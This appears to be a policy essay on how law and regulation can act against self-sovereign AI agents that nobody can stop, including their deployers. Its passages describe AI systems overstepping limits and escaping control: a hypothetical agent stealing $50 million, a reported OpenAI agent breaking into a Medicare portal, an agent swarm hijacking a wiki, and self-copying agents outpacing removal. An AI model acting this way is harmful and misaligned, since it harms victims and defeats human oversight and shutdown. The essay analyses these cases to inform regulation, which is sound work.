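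Hu and Fangting imagine an Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir did not come forward, a community would vote on a new owner. They write that thieves might defeat the standard by bribing officials to register a living owner as dead, and that an agent might defeat it by hiring people to pose as its owner. The standard could also fail more simply, because heirs can usually refuse an inheritance, and few would accept an agent that nobody can stop and that might already owe $50 million.

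Under existing English law, property left ownerless when a company is dissolved generally passes to the Crown, which can refuse it. The government could therefore legally own an orphaned agent's wallet without being able to access it.

### Which courts can act

Finding the deployer is not enough if no available court has power over them. Four links might supply that power.

| Link to the court's territory | What it can support | Main weakness |
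|---|---|---|
| The deployer lives there | Almost any claim against the deployer | The victims must know who and where the deployer is |
| The victim lives there | A claim in some countries, especially if the harm also happened there | Usually not enough by itself in the United States |
| The server is there | Orders to the host for records or to cut the power | The agent may move, and the deployer may never have been there |
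| The asset is there | An order to freeze the money or hand it over | A coin in a private wallet has no obvious location |

In the United States, harming someone connected with a state is not enough to give that state's courts power over the defendant. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer at Atlanta's airport seized cash from two gamblers, who sued him in Nevada. The US Supreme Court ruled that Nevada's courts had no power over the officer, even though the gamblers had ties to Nevada.

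Suppose a programmer lives in Lisbon and her agent steals from a lending service in California. A California court's jurisdiction over her may depend on whether she aimed her conduct at the state. She could argue that she didn't, because the agent chose its own target. The victims would reply that if the agent is her instrument, its choices count as hers. American courts have not settled how this rule applies to agents that choose their own targets.

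Ooki was an easier case because people had done so much in the United States. A federal statute let Orrick count the DAO's links with the whole country, not just California. The DAO had offered its software to Americans, token holders had voted from inside the country, and Bean had advertised the platform on Twitter while there. An agent with no voters or promoters would have fewer such links.

Victims of cryptocurrency theft may have a better route to court. In *Ion Science v. Persons Unknown* (2020), an English judge provisionally treated Bitcoin as located where its owner is domiciled. That can be the victim's own country, so a court there may be able to act even when nobody knows who the thief is.

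### Judgments that stop at the border

A deployer may also live in a country that will not enforce the judgment. English courts generally enforce an American money judgment only if the defendant was in the United States when the case began or agreed to the American court's authority. If a deployer in London ignored a lawsuit in California, the victims would probably have to sue again in England to collect. Courts also traditionally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so the CFTC would have had particular trouble collecting its fine from token holders abroad.

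Treaties help only a little. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes it easier to enforce one member's court judgments in another. Its members include the European Union and the United Kingdom, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. The convention's main rule for non-contractual harm covers death, injury and the loss of tangible property, so it probably excludes stolen cryptocurrency. A judgment from the country where the deployer lives would qualify on a different ground, so victims are usually better off suing there, if they can find out where that is.

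### The responsibility gap and the missing defendant

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them would be unfair. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. This "responsibility gap" can exist even when everyone involved is known, because none of them had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Others doubt how common such gaps are. Peter Königs (2022) argues that people who believe in them need to explain when and why they arise.

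The situations above do not support, as a general claim, Hu and Rong's view that their accountability gap is "more radical still" because it leaves no person whose knowledge or control anyone could examine. A pseudonymous deployer may have known the risk and could have kept an off switch. As in an unsolved burglary, the difficulty is then identifying the person responsible, which makes the case morally simpler than those that troubled Matthias. A dead deployer may have been just as responsible, though nobody can now question or punish them.

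The claim is more plausible for an agent's distant descendants, but the difficulty there is mostly the older problem that perhaps nobody could have foreseen or prevented what the descendant did.

Hu and Rong are more convincing about remedies. Strict liability can close much of the older gap for victims, but it doesn't help when no court can find the person who should pay. Account records and customer checks can identify that person, but they can't make them blameworthy. If a tenth-generation agent caused harm and its first deployer had used a pseudonym, a court would need both kinds of remedy. With only the records, it might spend years tracing the deployer and then learn that she had never heard of the agent that did the damage.

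## How far existing AI regulation reaches when no operator can comply

A regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. It can demand a license, a test or a safety report before anything goes wrong, which should help against deployers who are hard to trace afterward. But somebody still has to do what the regulator demands. Hu and Rong argue that every rule of this kind, from licensing to imprisonment, presupposes the four conditions that a rule built into a payment system can do without:

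1. *Identifiability*: the authorities can find a person or organization to instruct, license or punish.
2. *Detectability*: they can observe and document whether that party complies.
3. *Jurisdictional authority*: some government has legitimate power over that party.
4. *Responsiveness*: the party can understand the rule and act on it, and its actions change what the agent does.

The incapacitation gap is a failure of responsiveness. Hu and Rong conclude that it is a "category error" to govern decentralized AI by instructing people, whether before or after launch.

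Whether an operator can comply with a rule depends on when the rule applies. The programmer whose trading agent stole $50 million could have obeyed any rule about its design the day before she launched it. A rule that applies before launch can therefore satisfy responsiveness even if no one can stop the agent later. It does not solve identifiability, because an anonymous deployer can ignore a design rule as easily as a shutdown order.

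### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most detailed law to consider here, and legislators amended it in the summer of 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

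| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices, such as some kinds of harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties on companies that supply general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
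| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, leave some doubt about how these terms apply to self-sovereign agents. Providers include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name or trademark, even for their own use. If the programmer lives in Lisbon, she fits that definition fairly well on launch day. If she used a pseudonym, she could argue that it was not her "own name", though a court would have little reason to let her benefit from hiding her identity.

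A deployer is someone who uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Once the programmer has given up every means of control, the agent no longer seems to be under her authority. Someone who releases an agent as art may also fall within the exception for personal activity. So a person could stop being a deployer by giving up control, and would then escape the duties to monitor a high-risk system and suspend its use. She might still be a provider, but a provider's duties mostly concern the system's design.

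The EU AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the European Union if people use the system's output inside it. An operator who moved to another continent would therefore not be exempt, though collecting a fine there would be much harder.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules. An agent that writes to strangers would usually fall under the transparency rules, so its provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI. The provider can do this before launch, and the disclosure will keep working without the provider's involvement, but it will not prevent the agent from stealing. Hu and Rong add that the open-source exemptions assume an identifiable provider and do not mention pseudonymous developers or self-sustaining agents.

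One of the 2026 amendments does address lost control. It bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's explanatory text, a provider that still controls its system, for instance through a website, should follow up reports of misuse. Other providers must correct problems only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, including as open source. But if such images are a foreseeable result, every provider needs adequate safeguards before release. Legislators could use the same approach for unstoppable agents, except that they could not excuse a provider from later corrections because of how it released the agent, since the release is what made the agent dangerous.

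### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the Act comes closest to prohibiting self-sovereign agents. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interrupting them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them safely. A provider who deliberately leaves out any such procedure cannot comply. The duty applies while the provider still controls the design.

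Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. The Act lists the uses that qualify, among them hiring, credit scoring and the management of critical infrastructure. The list does not include trading one's own cryptocurrency or selling novelty tokens as Spore.fun's agents do. Article 14 would therefore not apply to the trading agent even after December 2027.

Classification also depends largely on the purpose the provider intended. An agent built to trade might later start screening job applicants because it needs people to do physical work. That use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the provider never intended it. Regulators could say that the provider should have foreseen it, and the Act does require providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only once a system counts as high-risk.

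Agents launched before the deadline may also be exempt. Under the European Union's rules, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system into service before the rules start can keep supplying units of the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A company could put an unstoppable hiring agent into service in November 2027 and argue that exact copies made in 2030 are units of the same model, although the text was plainly meant for manufacturers with a production line. The argument would be weaker for Spore.fun's offspring because they vary at random.

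A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply fully. An agent that rewrites its own code could make such a change itself, leaving the company responsible for adding a stop button to a system it cannot access. Regulators could fine the company, which might discourage others, but the fine would not add a stop button to the agent.

### Reports and recalls

Once an AI system is on the market, the EU AI Act relies on incident reports and on orders to withdraw the system. Providers of high-risk systems must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most severe cases. This duty will have little practical effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which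 is part of the European Commission.

A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The $50 million theft might count as serious harm to property, though lawyers could again dispute whether digital coins are property. Either way, the programmer would have no duty to report it, because her agent is not high-risk and she did not supply the model. A company that published the model might have to report the theft, but it would probably not detect the theft itself and would learn of it from the news.

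The EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure *aiming* to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. An order that nobody can carry out would therefore still be a recall. A withdrawal only keeps a system from reaching the market, so it cannot stop an agent already running.

Regulators have stronger powers under the EU's general product safety rules, and the amendments confirm that the AI Office has these powers too. They can order a business to destroy a dangerous product or make it inoperable. If there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk, they can also have internet companies restrict access to a website or app. Regulators can use this second power even when the deployer can't be identified or doesn't respond. But restricting access to an agent's website doesn't stop the agent from contacting people in other ways, and the agent might not need a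 website at all.

The division of work between regulators is also awkward. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An agent that an individual builds on someone else's open-weight model will normally go to a national authority instead. National authorities, some of which were set up late, will therefore handle the agents that may have no operator, while the AI Office supervises the companies that are easiest to find.

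### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

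The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers loss of control, including a model that evades the control of its developer or user and one that commits theft without meaningful human oversight. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The $50 million theft is a twentieth of the damage threshold. A loss of control below these thresholds is generally reportable only if it kills or injures somebody, or if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

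The programmer has no duties under SB 53 because she has not trained a model at the scale the law covers. The developer of the open-weight model she used may have some, but publishing a safety framework does not give that developer access to her agent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and amendments have brought its scope close to that of California's law. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under both laws, the state can easily identify and establish jurisdiction over a company like OpenAI, but it relies on the company for detection because it mostly learns what the company reports.

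Neither statute requires an off switch. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Even that bill covered only the models and modified copies that the developer controlled. Its drafters evidently recognized that a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

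### The order to withdraw two models

The US government has no comparable statute, but it has acted more forcefully. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, and recent events support that reading. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

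The Anthropic order met all four conditions. The government knew whom to address, the company was American, and anyone with an account could check whether the models were still available. Most importantly, Anthropic runs these models for its customers, so it could withdraw them by refusing requests. Such an order can even affect agents whose deployers nobody can identify. If a self-sovereign agent had relied on one of the two models, it would have lost access like every other customer.

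The agent might not have stopped for long. Hu and Rong emphasize that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. A harness can often work with several models, so an agent could switch to another company's model or to one it had downloaded. The order would have made the agent less capable, perhaps much less, but would not have ended it.

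Suppose the Commerce Department sent the same order to a company that had published its model's weights a month earlier. The company could delete the files from its own page and refuse to release the next version, but it could not remove the copies on other people's computers. Hu and Rong note that modified versions of an open-weight model appear within days of release, and cite research concluding that such models can "spread irreversibly". The order would also have a weaker legal basis, because American export controls generally exclude software and technology already published without restrictions.

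A few models may have no single company that a government could give orders to. Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that a scattered group of computers trained together, and Covenant-72B, which participants who did not have to trust each other trained over the public internet. No participant can halt a collectively trained model alone, a difficulty that Hu and Rong say another researcher has named the "No-Off Problem". But a company, Prime Intellect, organized INTELLECT-2, so at least until the model was finished, there was an identifiable company that a government could have ordered to stop coordinating the training.

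These examples suggest that the government has the most influence just before a company publishes a model's weights. A review during the 30 days of access could test whether the model can copy itself or break into computers. After publication, the same finding would be little more than a warning to others. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of how the government conducts such reviews. That makes it hard to know whether reviewers examine what will happen when strangers run the model, or only how the company will run it.

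### Singapore's rules for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organizations to assess the risks before deployment, limit which tools and data an agent can use, and have people approve significant actions. It also advises them to give each agent an identity linked to a person or organization that answers for it, and to plan how to take an agent offline if it malfunctions.

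Singapore's framework is more responsive to the problem than most binding law, because it advises deployers to keep control before they have lost it and isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses. A company that followed it could not deploy a self-sovereign agent. But the framework is voluntary, and the programmer wanted an agent without an off switch, so advice to include one would not have changed her mind. Singapore could make parts of the framework compulsory, but its authorities would then need to find deployers and check what they had done, two problems that voluntary guidance largely avoids.

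Checking is difficult even with ordinary self-hosted agents. *Governing AI that actually listens*, by Juraj Mavračić, founder of the company Symbiotic Dynamics, uses the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026 and runs on the user's own hardware. Mavračić observes that no central party can see what such agents do once people deploy them. His remedy, much like AULA's, is to have software check each of an agent's actions against rules that travel with the agent.

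Unlike an instruction to the deployer, such rules can keep working after the deployer has died or lost control. Sealed hardware would also protect them from tampering. But a deployer who doesn't want the rules can leave them out, and someone running open-source software on their own machine can usually remove them. The proposal therefore works much better for a hospital that wants its insulin pump to operate safely, one of Mavračić's examples, than for someone who wants to release a swarm of agents.

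### The Medicare breach

Detection can fail even when a known company runs the agent, keeps extensive records and could switch it off. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

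OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, it sent an email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

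These delays had different causes, and a reporting law would address only some of them. The 29-day delay is the easiest to fix, because OpenAI knew what had happened and a short deadline would have required it to disclose it. The initial delay is harder to fix, because deadlines in California, New York and the EU generally start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. A company that searches its records slowly can still report on time, so a law would also have to require companies to look for incidents.

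Existing reporting laws might not have covered this breach. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it probably would not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. If the portal had been European, OpenAI could have argued that reading program files and spending data was not serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The EU AI Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether an internal agent that ends up on a live government website is still part of a test.

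OpenAI failed to disclose at least one other incident. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of the company's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

Australia's response focuses on companies like OpenAI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents. This requirement would be broader than California's definition and would probably have covered the Medicare breach. The review also found that the government's own procedures worked for malicious attacks but were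 not designed to recognize a new kind of incident like this one.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, with legislation due in 2027. The government plans a dedicated regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify it rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that develop a harmful model and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As described, the offense would not cover the programmer with the trading agent, because she is not a company and did not develop the model.

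The breach suggests that some harms caused by self-sovereign agents would be hard to detect. OpenAI had records to search, whereas a deployer whose agent runs in sealed hardware may have none. If such an agent quietly copied data from a government portal, perhaps nobody would ever find out. But the lending service's customers would notice a $50 million theft within hours. Hu and Rong's claim that sealed hardware undermines detectability is therefore too broad. It holds for secret copying and many breaches of design rules, but much less for harm that the victims notice themselves.

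### Each tool against an unstoppable agent

The table below applies these tools to the trading agent. In the identifiability column, "Depends" means the answer depends on whether the deployer used a pseudonym. Because the tools aimed at large companies target someone other than the person who launched the agent, they do well on identifiability and jurisdiction but fail on responsiveness.

| Tool | Identifiable addressee | Detectable breach | Jurisdiction | Addressee able to change the agent |
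|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU stop-button rule (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Depends, and the rule covers only high-risk systems | Yes, if regulators can inspect the design | Wide on paper, weak abroad | Yes before launch, no afterward |
| EU recall or withdrawal order | Depends | Yes, if the agent keeps acting in public | Wide on paper, weak abroad | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, but only the developer of a very large model | Mostly through the developer's own reports | Yes, for companies operating in the state | No, once others have downloaded the model |
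| Federal access before release | Yes, the leading AI companies | No breach to detect, since access is voluntary | Yes, for American companies | Only before the company publishes the weights |
| Commerce Department withdrawal order | Yes, the company that supplies the model | Yes for a hosted model, no for private copies | Yes, for American companies | Yes for a hosted model, no for a downloaded one |
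| Singapore's framework for agents | Depends | No breach to detect, since the framework is voluntary | Not needed for advice | Yes before launch, no afterward |
| Australia's planned reporting duty | Yes, for AI companies | Only if the company looks and the harm leaves a trace | Likely for companies doing business there | No, because a report does not stop the agent |

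## Does acting against people, assets or code stop a running agent?

When nobody can change a running agent, a government can still arrest the people who built it, go after its money, or forbid everyone else to deal with its code. American and Dutch authorities tried versions of all three against Tornado Cash, a service for obscuring cryptocurrency payments that Hu and Rong use to illustrate the incapacitation gap. Tornado Cash followed fixed rules and was not an AI, but it is the closest tested precedent because no self-sovereign agent is known to have faced a comparable campaign.

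### A service its makers could not alter

Payments on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can follow their money. Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, made payments hard to trace. A user paid a fixed amount, such as 100 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a pool run by a smart contract and kept a secret code. Later the user proved they had the code and withdrew the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people had deposited the same amount, an observer had a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit.

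The developers could at first change the pools. They gave up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that made at least twenty contracts immutable (Willett, 2024, *Van Loon v. TREA*). Holders of a token called TORN could still vote on optional features, but not on the pools. An attacker who won control of the voting in May 2023 gained no power over the pools.

### The sanctions and the prosecutions

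On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. OFAC said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used the service to launder more than $7 billion. The sanctions covered its website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts.

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the three founders, the same week. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the Dutch judiciary's announcement, reports a sentence of five years and four months for laundering over $2 billion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* puts the sum at $1.2 billion. The court did not accept that the code's independence excused Pertsev, since he had helped design it that way. The argument that the release itself is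 the wrongful act thus succeeded in a criminal court.

Pertsev's conviction is not final. A court later let him leave prison to work on his appeal, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. His lawyer was still discussing the appeal at an industry conference in 2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) from the DeFi Education Fund, a group that campaigns for such developers.

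American prosecutors charged the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on them.

The pools kept working throughout. Pertsev could not have stopped them from prison or from home, and neither could the judges who sentenced him.

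### Van Loon and property that nobody can own

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled against them in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in November 2024.

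The appeal depended on the meaning of "property" in a 1977 statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Judge Don Willett, who wrote the opinion, took property to mean something that a person can own, and ownership to require at least some control, including the right to keep others out. Nobody can change or remove the immutable pools, so nobody can keep others out of them. He concluded that the pools are not property and that the Treasury had no power to block them.

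The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything on the Treasury's list is something a person can own, and that the pools are neither contracts nor services. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, as an inventor profits from a patent. The court found that the fees came from separate, alterable contracts, and saw no evidence that Tornado Cash received them.

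The holding covers less of an AI agent than it may seem to. People can own an agent's coins, even if they can't own its code. The agent's model also has to run on a machine, and the machine's owner can shut the agent out by cutting the power, which no one could do to the pools. But the statute requires a foreign interest, so it would be of little use against an agent that an American launched and no foreigner owns.

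Willett treated alterable contracts differently, because their developers could disconnect them if they chose to comply. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* concludes that developers who make their contracts upgradeable may bring them back within the Treasury's reach. A developer who wants to avoid sanctions so has a reason to give up control, much as the European product liability rules give a manufacturer a reason to destroy its own access. Willett suggested that Congress might update the statute, which would be the obvious way to remove this incentive.

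The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on March 21, 2025.

### How far use fell

The court remarked that the sanctions did not prevent North Korean hackers from retrieving their money. They could still do so through the software, but other people changed their behavior a great deal.

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examined every transaction in Tornado Cash's ETH pools from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions.

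| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72 percent. The market value of all TORN tokens dropped by about 60 percent within days.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) followed the service on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until June 2025. It reports a steeper fall, of more than 90 percent on every chain within a month. Part of the difference comes from the starting point. The paper gives Ethereum's average before the sanctions as more than 3,800 deposits a week, but its table counts only 201,751 deposits over the whole five and a half years, about one year's worth at that rate,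 so the 3,800 must describe a busy period. The 72 percent is the better estimate of the lasting effect, and the 90 percent may fairly describe the first shock.

The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues find that balances recovered after a wave of withdrawals, and that all but the 100 ETH pool ended up larger on average than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and went on shrinking. That does not match their table, which shows 40,088 deposits and 38,794 withdrawals in the 100 ETH pool, leaving 1,294 deposits, or 129,400 ETH, in June 2025. Adding the three smaller pools brings the total to about 148,000 ETH, roughly twice what a two-thirds loss would have left,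 so Tornado Cash still held a great deal of money even though fewer people were using it.

Cristodaro and colleagues found no substantial rebound after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, and concluded that lost confidence is hard to restore. Their data end only 90 days later, when Pertsev's appeal was unresolved and Storm was about to stand trial, so users still had reasons to stay away. Neither study could compare Tornado Cash with a similar service that escaped sanctions. Cryptocurrency prices had slumped earlier in 2022, but a general slump is very unlikely to have caused such a sharp break in the week of the announcement.

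### Which intermediaries complied

Most of the fall came from people and companies with something to lose. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so users had to deal with the contracts directly. Some exchanges blocked payments involving the listed addresses. Makers of wallet software disabled access or displayed warnings, and some companies that pass transactions on to the blockchain refused to handle those involving Tornado Cash. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at Tornado Cash addresses.

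Compliance was weaker among the people who write the ledger. On Ethereum, specialists called builders choose which transactions go into each new block, and validators called proposers then pick a block to add. Many large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year, until the Texas court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks then stopped. The timing suggests that many had been waiting to learn whether the sanctions were lawful. The two largest proposers, with 40 percent of blocks between them, never stopped accepting blocks that contained these transactions.

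One large builder, Titan, which built 10.6 percent of all blocks, also carried on. Brownworth and colleagues see this dependence on a single company as a sign that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. It also shows that a banned service needs little cooperation. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if Titan had been the only willing builder, a transaction would have waited about nine blocks on average, or just under two minutes. If the only willing builder had built 1 percent of blocks, the average wait would have been about 20 minutes. The service can therefore stay almost as fast as before for those still willing to use it, even when 90 percent of the market refuses.

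Blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions carried fees 15 to 23 percent lower than others, so the builders and proposers who tolerated these transactions did not do it for the money. Brownworth and colleagues infer that they acted on principle, but some may not have checked whether their blocks contained any.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Tornado Cash's pools had no running costs because users paid the network for each transaction, so the pools could sit idle for years and still work. An AI agent has to pay for computing even when it has no customers, so a loss of business that only shrank Tornado Cash could bankrupt an agent. Developers interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* pointed out that agents also usually depend on outside models and data.

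Tornado Cash differs from an agent in other ways that make sanctions look more promising than they should. A service that hides people in a crowd becomes less useful as the crowd leaves, so each departure encourages the next, but an agent that writes software for clients does not get worse at it when half of them leave. Sanctions on Tornado Cash also relied on a fixed list of addresses, which was possible because an immutable contract stays at the same address. An agent is not tied to one address, so customers who would obey a ban may not know they are dealing with a banned agent.

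Hu and Rong argue that defunding an agent is no longer effective once the agent covers its own costs. This is true when a sponsor stops paying, but customers who leave or an exchange that freezes an account can still cut off the agent's money. An agent that depends on its earnings is more exposed to both than one with a generous sponsor.

### When revenue covers cost

One of the two conditions Qu and colleagues set for an agent to keep itself going is that its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent earns $500 a week, spends $300 and has saved $3,200. If a ban then cuts its business by 72 percent, as happened to Tornado Cash, its revenue falls to $140 a week, less than its costs.

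If its costs stay at $300, it loses $160 a week and runs out of money after 20 weeks. In general,

weeks until the money runs out = savings ÷ (weekly cost − weekly revenue)

But some costs fall when there is less work. If only $100 of the $300 is fixed and the other $200 varies with the amount of business, the agent's weekly costs drop to $156. It then loses $16 a week and lasts 200 weeks, almost four years. Whether the same ban stops an agent within months or only after years therefore depends mostly on the agent's fixed costs.

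The condition therefore shows whether an agent can run indefinitely, but not how soon it will stop. If the agent that stole $50 million never earns another dollar, it fails the condition, but it could still run on the stolen money for longer than any of its victims live. Even running out of money may not stop an agent permanently, since somebody could later pay to restart the program.

### When copies appear faster than others remove them

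The second condition concerns agents that copy themselves. Qu and colleagues write it as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which working new copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which others remove old ones. Starting from 10 copies, if three appear and investigators remove two each week, there are 20 copies after ten weeks. If investigators remove four a week instead, there are none.

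The rate at which new copies appear probably depends on how many already exist, while a team of investigators can remove only a limited number in a given time. Suppose each copy produces a new one every five weeks on average, and the team removes four a week. The two rates are equal at 20 copies (4 ÷ 0.2). If there are 10 copies, they produce two a week and the total falls, but if there are 30, they produce six a week and the total grows. The same team can therefore succeed in the first month and fail in the sixth without any change in its budget, which is a strong argument for detecting such agents early.

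Limited revenue can keep the number of copies below that point. If each copy costs $150 a week and customers will pay $1,500 a week in total, the market supports only 10 copies. The team will then win as long as it keeps working. Cutting off revenue and removing copies work better together than either does alone. On Spore.fun, where an agent reproduces only once its token is valuable enough, a fall in demand would reduce reproduction as well as income. Stolen money removes this limit, since $50 million could pay for hundreds of copies without any customers.

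Even if copies are removed faster than they appear, the agent survives until the last one is gone, because a single copy that investigators missed can start replicating again.

### Seizing the agent's money

Whether a court can freeze or seize an agent's funds, as Qu and colleagues want, depends on who is able to move the money.

| Where the agent keeps its money | Who can carry out the order | Likely result |
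|---|---|---|
| An account at an exchange | The exchange | The agent loses the money, and victims can get it back |
| A dollar-backed token in the agent's own wallet | The company that issues the token, if it has kept the power to freeze it | The agent cannot spend it, and the issuer may be able to replace it for the victims |
| A smart contract that somebody can alter | Whoever has the power to alter it | The court can have the money moved |
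| A wallet shared with the developer | The developer | The developer can hand over whatever is there |
| A wallet whose only key is in sealed hardware | Nobody | The money stays where it is |

The situation in the third row has already occurred. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered the operators of Oasis, a cryptocurrency platform, to retrieve assets linked to a theft the year before. The suspected thief had placed the assets in Oasis contracts that the operators could upgrade, so they could move the assets without the thief's key. If the contracts had been immutable, the operators could not have carried out the order.

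A court can act against money without knowing who owns it. In *AA v. Persons Unknown* (2019), an English judge froze Bitcoin that an insurer had paid to anonymous hackers as a ransom, after investigators traced it to the Bitfinex exchange. The judge also ordered the exchange to disclose what it knew about the account holder. A claimant can also ask the court to declare that stolen coins still belong to the victim.

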